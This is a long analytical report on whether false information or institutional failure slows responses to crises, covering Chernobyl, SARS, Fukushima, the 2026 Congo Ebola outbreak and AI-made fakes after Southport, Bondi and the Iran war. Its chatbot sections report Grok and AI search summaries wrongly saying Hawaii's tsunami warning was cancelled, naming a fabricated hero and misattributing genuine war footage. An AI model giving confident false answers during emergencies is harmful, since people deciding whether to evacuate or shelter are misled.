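A false belief can also do harm in an evacuation even if it lasts only an hour. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had an opportunity to discuss basic income in the day before the final survey, about three times the overall figure, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effects fade within days. That would make a remark in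 June nearly harmless by a November election, but it would not protect someone deciding whether to evacuate now.

For these reasons, falsehoods may matter more in emergencies, but it does not follow that AI adds much. Old footage of another tsunami can also keep people on their phones. AI's clearest advantage here is speed. Simon and Altay note that a convincing deepfake now takes minutes to make instead of days. That difference hardly matters in a campaign lasting months, but a fake that takes days to make is useless if a wave will arrive in ninety minutes. An AI fake that shows the right harbour may also be more convincing than old footage from somewhere else.

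Platforms hold some of the data that could settle whether findings about everyday exposure to false posts also apply in emergencies. They could report each post, including videos on phones, that people in a danger zone saw between the alert and the impact, and compare this with what the same people saw the week before. Worldwide view counts are not enough, because a video with ten million views may have reached nobody in the zone or half of it. The everyday findings would carry over if false posts remained a small share of what residents saw and the same few heavy users saw most of them, but not if ordinary residents suddenly saw many more. Chatbot companies could add how many people in the zone asked about the emergency and how many got a wrong answer.

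Exposure data would still not show whether AI slowed anyone down. To test that, researchers could run evacuation drills with volunteers randomly divided into three groups. One would see only the official warning, another would also see old footage with a false caption, and the third would see the warning and an AI-made video of their own harbour. Researchers would then time how long each group took to leave. If the last two groups were equally slow, falsehoods would delay people but AI would not add to the delay. If the group with the AI video took longest, the sceptics would be wrong about emergencies even if they are right about elections. Volunteers in a drill would not feel the fear of a real wave, so the order in which the groups left would be more reliable than the number of minutes they took.

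## The case that institutions cause the worst delays

Many people who study disasters think institutions delay the response to a crisis more than false information does. In the crises they know best, officials learned of the danger late, kept it secret or misjudged it, which delayed the response by days or months. Rumours spread largely because officials had not given people the facts. On this view, a government that wants to respond faster should improve its laboratories, reporting rules and reputation before it tries to counter deepfakes.

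### Three late warnings

The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, is the classic example. Serhii Plokhy's history *Chernobyl* (2018) covers the first three days, given here in Moscow time:

- **26 April, 01:23.** A reactor explodes about three kilometres from Pripyat, a town of some 49,000 people.
- **26 April, morning.** The plant's director reports a radiation level of 3.6 roentgens an hour, the highest reading that the instruments in use can show.
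- **26 April, late evening.** A government commission decides to evacuate the town.
- **27 April, 14:00.** Buses start to leave, almost 37 hours after the explosion.
- **28 April, morning.** Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, 1,100 kilometres away, detect the fallout.
- **28 April, 21:00.** Soviet television reads out a few sentences about an accident, nearly 68 hours after it happened.

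At Chernobyl, verification failed first, because the plant director reported an instrument's upper limit as if it were a measurement. The failure to warn the public lasted longer. Pripyat's children went to school on the Saturday of the accident, and residents learned of the evacuation about an hour before the buses left. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual. The United Nations committee on radiation counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or teenagers, and linked a large share of them to contaminated milk drunk in the first weeks. A prompt warning about milk would have cost almost nothing. With little official information available, rumours spread, and an American news agency reported 2,000 dead when two people had died.

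SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, began in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Yanzhong Huang describes the official response in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004):

- **16 November 2002.** The first known patient falls ill in the city of Foshan.
- **27 January 2003.** Investigators send the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". For three days, nobody with permission to open it is available.
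- **8 February.** Text messages about a deadly flu in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, begin to spread.
- **11 February.** Officials acknowledge 305 cases and five deaths, 87 days after the first patient fell ill.
- **21 February.** An infected doctor from Guangzhou checks into a Hong Kong hotel, where he infects guests who carry the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.
- **20 April.** China dismisses its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raises the capital's count from 37 cases to 339.

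Doctors had detected the disease and investigators had verified it, but no public warning followed because Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Secrecy accounts for most of the 15 days between the report and the announcement, but not for all 87 days, because at first nobody knew that the cases were connected. The text messages were closer to the truth than the official silence, although some recipients bought vinegar to fumigate their homes, which was useless.

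The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows that a democratic government can also fail to share information it has. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where a radioactive plume would travel.

- **11 March 2011, 14:46.** An earthquake strikes, and the tsunami that follows cuts off the plant's power.
- **11 March, 21:23.** The government orders everyone within three kilometres to leave.
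- **12 March, 18:25.** After an explosion at the plant, it extends the zone to 20 kilometres. Thousands of people from the town of Namie move to its Tsushima district, to the north-west.
- **14 March.** The science ministry gives SPEEDI forecasts to the US military.
- **15 March.** Wind and rain bring heavy fallout down to the north-west. Namie's evacuees leave Tsushima that day, without having seen a forecast.
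- **23 March.** The government publishes its first SPEEDI map.

Officials had the forecasts, but nobody passed them to the prime minister's office or the towns, so the process failed between verification and decision. SPEEDI, the forecasting system, required a figure for how much radiation the plant was releasing. The instruments that measured this had lost power, so operators entered an assumed amount. The government's inquiry committee concluded that the forecasts would still have helped towns choose when and in which direction to leave, but Parliament's commission thought them too unreliable to base an evacuation on. Both can be right, since a forecast may be too crude for drawing an evacuation boundary and still good enough to warn people away from a particular valley.

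These cases are famous because institutions failed badly in them, so they are poor evidence of how often institutions fail. Two of the three also date from before social media, when rumours had fewer ways to slow a response. They do show that a response can lose days or weeks even when false information plays no part.

### Why officials keep quiet

Officials often withhold facts because they expect people to panic. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to Japan's prime minister, gave this as a reason when he apologised in May 2011 for holding back the SPEEDI data. Disaster sociologists have argued for seventy years that this expectation is mostly wrong.

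Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of disaster research, studied interviews with disaster survivors for *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954). He defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore reason and one another. He found that it was rare, and that frightened people far more often looked for their relatives, helped strangers and left in an orderly way. Panic occurred mainly when people believed that they were in immediate danger, that their way out was closing and that nobody would help them.

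A fake AI-generated video of a destroyed coast road could convince people that their way out is closed, one of the few beliefs that could cause the panic officials fear.

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess described three patterns: leaders who fear that the public will panic, leaders who cause panic, and leaders who panic themselves. The third does the most damage because leaders control police, transport and information. *Metaphors Matter* (2006), by Kathleen Tierney and colleagues, describes such a case after Hurricane Katrina. Within three days of the storm reaching New Orleans, amid news reports of widespread looting and violence, officials took police off rescue work and sent them after looters. Reporters later found that most of the killings described in the city's shelters had not happened.

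Katrina only partly supports the case against institutions, because a false picture of the city helped produce the bad decision. The research on panic also covers less than it seems to. Quarantelli's definition excludes panic buying and the mass departure from around Three Mile Island, where people left for reasons that made sense to them. Even if nobody panics, an official may be right to worry that too many people will take the only road out.

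### Trust and infection rates

Secrecy and error may also slow the next response, if people remember them. The best-known evidence on trust is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in The Lancet in 2022. The researchers adjusted modelled estimates of infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 for conditions such as season, income, altitude and population density. They then used linear regression to find which national characteristics were associated with lower adjusted rates. The characteristics they tested were 12 indices of pandemic preparedness, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

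The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infections, but higher trust and lower government corruption were associated with fewer infections. Denmark ranks higher than about three-quarters of countries on trust. The researchers calculated that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%) if every country had matched Denmark's trust in government, and 40.3% fewer (24.3% to 51.4%) if every country had matched its trust in other people.

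Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, which the researchers did not claim to have shown. A competent government may both earn trust and control a virus well, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other. The study also relied on estimated infections, left most of the variation between countries unexplained, and did not measure delay.

The results also give the institutional view only partial support. Trust in other people, which may reflect how far people expect their neighbours to follow the rules too, had about three times the estimated effect of trust in government. If the preparedness indices are accurate, their failure to predict infections is evidence against the idea that better laboratories and plans are enough.

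### How Congo missed an Ebola outbreak

The largest outbreak of 2026 shows both kinds of delay. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its 17th Ebola outbreak on 15 May, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) said in August that the outbreak began in February, based on genetic sequencing, and that clinicians had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. The virus therefore spread for 76 to 103 days before the declaration.

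Investigators initially identified the first suspected case as a health worker in Bunia, the provincial capital, who fell ill on 24 April, according to WHO's May report (2026). Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs Congo's national biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that the Bunia laboratory tested its first samples on 30 April. The result was negative, but the laboratory's machine tests for the genetic material of particular viruses and could not detect Bundibugyo, the rare Ebola species behind this outbreak. Local authorities assumed there was no Ebola at all, although the test had ruled out only Zaire, the common species, according to WZID's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases*.

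According to Muyembe's account in a Reuters report republished by MyJoyOnline, the laboratory then set the samples aside instead of sending them to his institute in Kinshasa, which can identify other species. The samples eventually arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C, in quantities too small for many tests. By then mourners had handled the body of the health worker from Bunia, believing that a mystical illness had killed him. WHO learned on 5 May of an unexplained illness in the mining town of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. The Kinshasa institute identified the virus in mid-May.

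In Uganda, a hospital took a sample from an infected traveller on 11 May, and a laboratory confirmed the virus four days later. In Bunia, 15 days passed between the first test and the declaration. Uganda had an easier case, because its patient was already in a hospital with access to a capable laboratory.

Even so, the mistakes with the samples explain at most 15 of the 76 or more days. For the rest of the time, apparently nobody with the power to order the right test suspected Ebola. WHO's May report described "a critical four-week detection gap", although the dates it gave were less than three weeks apart. It attributed the gap to low suspicion among clinicians and to other fevers that masked the disease, and did not list rumour as a cause.

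Others blame foreign aid cuts. Lievin Bangali of the International Rescue Committee told Reuters that these had severely weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo. The cuts can't be the whole explanation, because West Africa's epidemic of 2014 to 2016 also went undeclared for about three months, long before them. But Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) counts 246 suspected cases when this outbreak was announced, five times as many as when West Africa's was.

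### Denial and attacks

The announcement came after weeks of unexplained deaths, and many residents already had their own explanations. DW's *How disinformation in Congo is worsening Ebola epidemic* (2026) reports that people in Mongbwalu spoke of a coffin that killed those around it, and that others believed aid workers were spreading the virus through the antennas on their vehicles. Kabumba and Adetayo (2026) report in *As Ebola spreads in Congo, a radio station tries to stop health misinformation* that some dismissed the outbreak as a "Western conspiracy". A Bunia man told them that the hospital did not separate Ebola patients from people with flu, and that he had concluded the whole thing was about money. He may have drawn a false conclusion from a real fault in the hospital.

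Within a week of the declaration, crowds began attacking treatment sites. Insecurity Insight, which tracks violence against aid work, records arson at Rwampara on 21 May and at Mongbwalu on 22 and 23 May in *Attacks on Ebola Response* (2026). At Mongbwalu, the crowd demanded the bodies of dead relatives and burned a Doctors Without Borders tent, and the organisation withdrew its staff. DW reports that 18 patients under observation disappeared. HIFA's *Violence against healthcare workers in DRC hampers Ebola response* describes a June burial in Bunia where a crowd beat Red Cross volunteers with spades and machetes because of a rumour that the coffin was empty. Hiru News reports that the BBC's verification team had identified 12 incidents of resistance by July and confirmed seven of them from footage.

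By 1 December, Congo had recorded 12,484 confirmed Ebola cases and 6,162 deaths (Herriman, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*, 2026). The country's previous worst outbreak, from 2018 to 2020, killed about 2,300 people. Many of the dead never reach a treatment centre. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports that 335 of the 512 people who died between 21 October and 3 November died in their communities. These deaths expose relatives who nurse the patient or wash the body.

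### Misinformation or history

WHO says that misinformation is hampering efforts to contain Ebola, and allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report from June, describes how. The charity ActionAid estimated that nearly one in three people in Ituri did not believe Ebola was real. Many patients sought care very late, families withheld the names of people they had met, and health workers were afraid to visit homes. Responders had identified 4,955 of the more than 20,000 contacts who may have needed monitoring.

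Nobody has worked out how much of that shortfall comes from disbelief. Ituri has poor roads and active armed groups, and ABC News describes strikes by unpaid health workers and shortages of protective gear. Violence against health care also preceded the rumours. Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2026) cites 325 reported attacks in the country in 2025, nearly three times the number for 2024.

Sriram Shamasunder rejects WHO's diagnosis in an essay that allAfrica (2026) republished as *Ebola Outbreak - a Crisis of History, Not Misinformation*. He writes for a group whose members have worked on epidemic responses in Guinea or the Navajo Nation. He accepts that the rumours are false, but argues that people find them plausible because eastern Congo has had decades of displacement, violence and mineral smuggling, with little outside help for children dying of malaria. Then strangers arrived with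 money to fight a single disease. Shamasunder considers the resulting distrust rational, so he expects fact-checking alone to achieve little.

His best evidence comes from the West African epidemic. In Guinea, families hid the sick and buried the dead at night. Responders, including two of the group, asked opposition politicians to back the campaign, sent anthropologists to listen to communities, and redesigned burials with their help. Enough people then cooperated, he writes, including some who may still have doubted that Ebola was real. If so, their behaviour changed before their beliefs did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that false belief was the main obstacle. However, this is the responders' own account, and it doesn't compare the results with those in places where they did none of this.

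People across eastern Congo share much the same past, so history alone cannot explain why crowds attacked when and where they did. A specific rumour, such as the one about the empty coffin, helps explain why violence broke out at a particular funeral.

The two sides are also closer than the essay's headline implies. In *BBC*, a digest of the broadcaster's reporting, Pakenham-Walsh quotes a June message in which WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called mistrust "the real battleground". In May, WHO advised working through local leaders and traditional healers and allowing for families' customs at burials. The two sides still disagree about whether responders should first answer the rumours or deal with the grievances that make them believable.

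### What part AI played

AI-made content has had only a small documented role in the outbreak. *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC and Uganda* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, is the fullest report on it. On 17 May, the day WHO publicised its emergency declaration, "AI-powered conspiracy channels" were among the accounts claiming that Ebola came from a laboratory, that the outbreak was planned or that doctors were hiding a cure. All the accounts identified in the report appeared to be American and aimed at Americans, and none of the posts drew a significant audience.

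Ange Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking service Balobaki Check, told Nehring and Sittig that rural misinformation in Congo starts in conversation and reaches social media later. Health authorities and established news outlets dominated a sample of about 30,000 posts on X, and the hostile material was mostly in replies to the news. In one week of June, Insecurity Insight (2026) examined 1,775 public posts and 3,282 comments from Congo and found almost all the harmful claims in comments on Facebook.

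This evidence covers mainly public posts from the first month. Rumours also circulated in private WhatsApp messages, which researchers cannot sample in the same way, so they could easily miss a fabricated voice recording there. But people can invent a story about a killer coffin without software, and Nehring and Sittig do not connect any of the attacks to AI.

### How distrust and falsehood feed each other

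Institutional failures and misinformation can contribute to the same delay. In Ituri, the outbreak was detected late, so people watched neighbours die for weeks without an official explanation, and rumours spread instead. The rumours led some patients to stay at home until they were close to death. Those who then went to a treatment centre often died there, which seemed to confirm that the centres were killing people. In Michigan Public's *Why are people attacking Ebola clinics?* (2026), the president of Doctors Without Borders Switzerland said the same belief was behind a 2019 attack on one of the organisation's centres. After the attacks of May 2026, patients fled and staff withdrew, so more people died at home.

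A bad institution can start this cycle, and a false story can keep it going after the institution has improved. Phones may also speed up the cycle. DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026) argues that the kind of misinformation is the same as in earlier outbreaks, but that a rumour which once spread on foot through markets and churches now crosses the country in minutes.

It is therefore hard to say which cause delayed the response more. Congo's health system lost two or three months once, before anyone had heard of the outbreak. Distrust adds a few days each time a family hides a fever or refuses to name a contact, for as long as the virus spreads. The early delay was probably the larger one for the first patients, but the later delays may have mattered more for someone who caught the virus in November from a relative who stayed at home.

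## What AI did to public information in crises from 2024 to 2026

Rumours about Ebola spread through Ituri without AI, and the AI-driven channels that pushed conspiracy theories about the outbreak drew few readers. AI has played a larger part in crises that people follow mainly on their phones. A February 2026 review of such crises by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) found AI-driven information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

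The count shows that AI-made falsehoods now turn up regularly after attacks and during wars, but it doesn't measure their effect. It includes any crisis in which somebody found AI content, so a riot that AI helped to inflame counts the same as an attack followed by a few fake pictures. It also leaves out crises in which nobody found any, so it doesn't show whether people found AI content in, say, 15 crises out of 20 or 15 out of 200.

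CETaS researcher Sam Stockwell writes in *Riot Starter* (2026) that AI enters a crisis at three points: people use it to make fabricated evidence or inflammatory material, AI-written news sites and networks of automated accounts spread such material, and chatbots draw on viral posts when users ask about live events. A picture made in the first hour can therefore reappear in a chatbot's answer and seem more authoritative than it did before.

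### Southport, July 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Police gave his age and home village and said he was born in Cardiff, but did not name him, as is usual for a suspect that age. Channel3Now, a website that looked like a news outlet, published a false name and described him as an asylum seeker.

Stockwell reports that the site's owners set it up through a service that offers AI-generated content to people who want passive income, and that apparently almost nobody edited what it published. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that CETaS concluded the purpose was to make money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, found in *From rumours to riots* (2024) that more than 18,000 accounts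 on X had mentioned the false name by 3 p.m. the next day.

Police said on 30 July that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked officers outside Southport's mosque, and riots spread to other English towns over the following week. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish the suspect's real name. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about him "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". But the police denial did not prevent the first riot, and some of the worst violence took place on the weekend after the real name became public.

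Southport shows the clearest effect on behaviour, but AI's share of that effect is hard to isolate. The rumour gave people who believed it a motive they would otherwise have lacked for attacking a mosque. But the police inspectorate's 2025 review of the disorder found that most offenders were local and that deprivation and falling trust in the police had contributed. Stockwell also describes AI-generated songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, and images of white men chasing caricatured Muslims. Extremists could already write songs without AI, but a credible-looking news site that cost almost nothing to run and earned its owner money from attention, whether or not its stories were true, was new. Regent cites CETaS's figure of more than 2,000 AI-run sites that resemble news outlets.

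A car ramming at Liverpool's football victory parade in May 2025 offers a partial comparison. Stockwell reports that inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking advertising revenue, produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Police described the driver that evening as a white British man, and no riots followed. The two crimes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the idea that automated accounts do most damage before officials release the facts.

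### The Pacific tsunami alert, July 2025

The tsunami alert is a better test of how AI affects people who must decide whether to evacuate. The earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center warned the whole state by 2:43 p.m., according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi. Forecasters expected the first wave shortly after 7 p.m., so people had more than four hours to leave the coast.

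The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok repeated its false claim that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled, and cited sources incorrectly. People complained of similar errors in the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Earlier falsehoods about evacuations usually came from neighbours or strangers, and a cautious person would check them against an official-looking source. In this case, many people got unreliable answers from the tool they were using to check.

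The official position also changed during the night, so the same reply could be dangerous at one hour and accurate at another. At 9:50 p.m. the Hawaiʻi Tourism Authority reported that the waves had been smaller than predicted but told people to stay away from the coast until the all-clear (*Tsunami Update #1*, 2025). The state declared the threat over on 30 July (Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency, *All Clear*, 2025). Judging the harm would require the time of each wrong reply, the status of the warning at that moment and the user's location, since a person who read "cancelled" at 6 p.m. was at risk in Honolulu but not in Ohio.

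No public evidence links a late departure to the videos or the chatbots. SAN's *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* reports that many residents of Hilo, on the island of Hawaiʻi, complained afterwards about evacuation bottlenecks and feared becoming trapped in a future disaster. The congestion suggests that many people believed the warning and left. Businger blamed poorly aligned emergency communication for the day's problems. Because the waves were small, mistakes would have been hard to detect, since anyone who went back to the beach too early came home unharmed and had no reason to report it.

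### Bondi Beach, December 2025

Two gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, and at least 15 people died. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. Within hours a rumour was circulating that his name was Edward Crabtree.

EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* traces the name to a fake Australian newspaper called The Daily, which published an interview with "Crabtree" under the byline of a senior crime reporter. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) found that the website was created on the day of the attack. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes the site as seemingly AI-generated.

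Grok then repeated the story. Startup Daily followed Grok's replies, which presented Crabtree as the hero for about an hour, then offered either man, and then called the Crabtree story AI-generated fake news. Some replies still gave the false name at four on Monday morning, hours after that correction. A corrected newspaper article is corrected for every later reader, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so one user can get the correction and the next the original error. Information Age found that the replies improved gradually as users kept objecting.

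An AI-generated image did more lasting harm. It showed a make-up artist applying fake blood to a man whom people took to be Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor who had given an interview while bandaged and bloodied. According to Stockwell, the image received more than 10 million views, was shared by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, and supported the conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok also falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries.

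The Australian news agency AAP quickly corrected both falsehoods, the name on 15 December and the image on 16 December, in Driver (2025), *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*. By then the attack was over, and neither falsehood affected where anyone should shelter. The documented harm is to the wounded man, to the Jewish community and to public belief in a real atrocity. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Fuels Misinformation After Bondi Beach Attack* (2025) classes the image as an AI incident because the false claims spread widely on social media. In effect, this treats spread as the harm and does not establish how many viewers believed the image or did anything differently.

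The same tools could be more dangerous while police are still looking for an attacker. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, people used AI tools to sharpen blurry FBI images of the suspect. The tools invented details and, in some versions, changed the shape of his face. Grok also named an uninvolved person as the killer, Stockwell writes. Anyone who relied on the sharpened images to find the suspect would have been looking for the wrong person or for someone who did not exist.

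### The war with Iran, 2026

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 produced more fakes than any of the earlier cases. In two weeks, the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos, including explosions that never happened and ruined streets in cities that had not been bombed (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). Synthetic clips of the war drew hundreds of millions of views, according to DigiconAsia's *AI disinformation campaigns surge in US/Israel-Iran war* (2026).

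Older methods of deception were also effective. Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, describes pro-Iranian accounts that posted old videos to exaggerate the damage, and people who passed off video-game footage as missile strikes. Governments and their media also made false claims in text. Euronews (2026) lists an Iranian report that four ballistic missiles had hit the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, which the US military denied on 1 March. It also lists a claim that 650 American troops had been killed or wounded in two days, when the US military had counted six deaths.

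The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, recorded 1,690 fact-checks by 34 organisations in March, of which 665 concerned the US–Israel war on Iran. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) also describes chatbots making verification harder. When users asked Grok about genuine footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, it said the footage came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also said that images of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon showed a traditional festival in Spain.

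War is also where false information could most directly lead to civilian deaths. Stockwell suggests that AI-made videos of missile strikes during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran may have added to the uncertainty of people looking for safe areas under bombardment. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it is based on the content of the videos, not on records of where people went.

### AI's share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers find

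EDMO's reports provide the best monthly data on how common AI-made falsehoods have become. The table covers the months with figures for both total fact-checks and those involving AI.

| EDMO's report for | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
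| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share rose quickly through the winter, reached 20% in January and again in March, and then fell in April. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that it fell because there were fewer big events and because OpenAI had closed its video app Sora. The first reason implies that AI-made falsehoods cluster around crises. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa surveyed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 or later, Agência Brasil (2026) reports.

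Even so, AI did not produce most of what was new in the war. Between February and March the number of fact-checks in EDMO's network rose by 437. Those involving AI rose by 127 and the rest by 310, so about 70% of the increase came from old footage, false captions, invented statements and other methods that predate the technology. (The number of organisations that reply varies a little between months, so the split is approximate.)

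These percentages are shares of fact-checking articles, not of what people see. EDMO's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network sends its members a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation they have detected. Fact-checkers pick claims that are popular and that they can disprove, and a fake with ten million views counts as one article, the same as a fake with ten thousand. This helps to explain why EDMO's figure is so much higher than the 1% that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for flagged social media content. The two figures cover different sets of falsehoods, and neither includes true posts.

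The network's lists also show that a false story's reach is a poor guide to the harm it does in a natural disaster. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists AI-made content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026, and says the people who posted such videos probably did it for money. Europeans who watched them did not have to decide whether to evacuate. A false video of a collapsing bridge or dam could matter a great deal to people in the flooded valleys, but European fact-checks cannot show whether they saw one.

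After an earthquake in Tingri, Tibet, in January 2025, an AI-made picture of a child under rubble spread widely, and police in neighbouring Qinghai detained a user who had falsely presented it as a scene from the disaster. Chinese law penalises false disaster reports as a disturbance of public order, so when officials say a post disrupted order, they are partly naming the offence. Showing that the post slowed the response would require separate evidence, such as rescue crews sent to the wrong place.

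### Chatbots and breaking news

Any chatbot that answers millions of questions will make some mistakes, so Grok's don't show how often chatbots are wrong. The broadest test of error rates is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and assessed about 3,000 answers. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, including poor sourcing in 31%. Major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, appeared in 20%, and these matter more than poor sourcing to somebody deciding whether to evacuate.

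NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a harder test in August 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about false claims then circulating in the news. They repeated the false claim in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share they answered correctly must have risen from 51% to 65%. Answering more questions made the chatbots both right and wrong more often. Most people would accept that in ordinary life, but during an evacuation, "I can't confirm this, check the county's website" may be more useful than an answer that is right two times out of three.

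Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so the percentages reflect how models performed in 2025. The cause of the errors is harder to remove. Stockwell explains that a model cannot have learned about an event that happened after its training, so it searches the web, which may hold little except rumour in the first hours. At Bondi, a fabricated newspaper published a full name and an interview before most real outlets had identified anyone. The same happened with footage during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan.

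A model that was better at reading its sources would detect that the newspaper was a few hours old, but it still could not report a fact that nobody had published. An average error rate for news questions therefore probably understates the rate in an emergency's first hour, though no large test has measured that rate directly. Researchers could measure it by putting a fixed set of prepared questions ("Is the evacuation order still in force?", "Which roads are closed?") to each chatbot every ten minutes from the first alert, then scoring the answers against the official log. This would show how accuracy changes over time.

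### Doubting what is real

During the Iran war, false claims circulated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. EDMO ranks the story among the four most widespread falsehoods in the EU that March, though it needed no fabricated evidence. When Israel released genuine videos of him, people called them AI-generated. They raised the same objection to each new video, so showing him alive could not persuade those who had made up their minds.

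Experiments partly support the fear that this will spread. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults real reports of politicians' scandals, and told some of them that the politician had dismissed the report as misinformation. The dismissal won back some support when participants read about the scandal, but not when they saw video of it. The experiments ran before convincing video generators were widely available, so dismissing video may work better now.

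General warnings about fakes can also backfire. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that people who read such a warning became more likely to think genuine political videos were fake, but no better at telling real videos from fake ones. Labeling content as AI-generated has a similar but milder effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that the label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, though by much less than a label reading "false".

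All of this evidence is about politics, where viewers lose nothing by doubting an inconvenient video. None of these experiments measured how much longer people spend checking information before they act when they have seen several fakes that week.

### The missing denominator

None of these numbers gives the share of crisis content that AI produced. The numerator is partly known: 110 fakes in two weeks, or 10 million views of one image. The denominator, everything that people saw about the event, is not. The quantity that matters would be

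*share = views of AI-made posts about the crisis ÷ views of all posts about the crisis,*

counted among people in the affected area, from the first alert until the all-clear.

Small differences in this share would change how many residents see a fake. Suppose each resident sees 30 posts about the emergency in the first hour. If 1% of views go to AI fakes and chance alone decides who sees them, the probability that a resident sees at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 15%, nearly everybody would see one. Real exposure is uneven, so fewer residents would see one in either case, but even a 1% share could expose thousands of people in a mid-sized city to a fake.

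A platform could measure the share of views that go to AI-made posts during a crisis by having trained reviewers check a random sample of views. Sampling posts instead would give an unseen video the same weight as a widely watched one. The reviewers would use any record of a post's origin and trace its footage where they could, because automatic detectors make too many errors to be relied on alone. With 10,000 sampled views, they could estimate a true share of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, plus any reviewer error. Science Feedback already takes similar measurements in Europe for misinformation in general, outside emergencies.

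AI-made posts are not all false or harmful, so reviewers would also need to record what each post would lead a resident to do, such as stay, leave or take another road. Without that record, nobody could compare the posts with traffic counts or phone-location data from the same hours. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes in *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* that there is no agreed framework for measuring the effects even of foreign state campaigns, which governments have studied for much longer than AI fakes.

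## Whether false information delays responders and the public

Fact-checkers' counts of fakes do not show whether the fakes made a rescue crew set out later or a family stay at home longer. Most of the research on delay concerns crises before generative AI, or ones in which AI played a small part, so it can show whether falsehoods slow people down but gives only indirect evidence of what AI adds.

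Studies of whether false information delays people are convincing when they compare those who encountered it with similar people who did not, and record what people did instead of what they said they would do. The best-known studies do only one of these. Responders should also be considered separately from the public because they work under orders, so one manager who believes a rumour can delay a thousand workers, while a resident who believes it delays one household.

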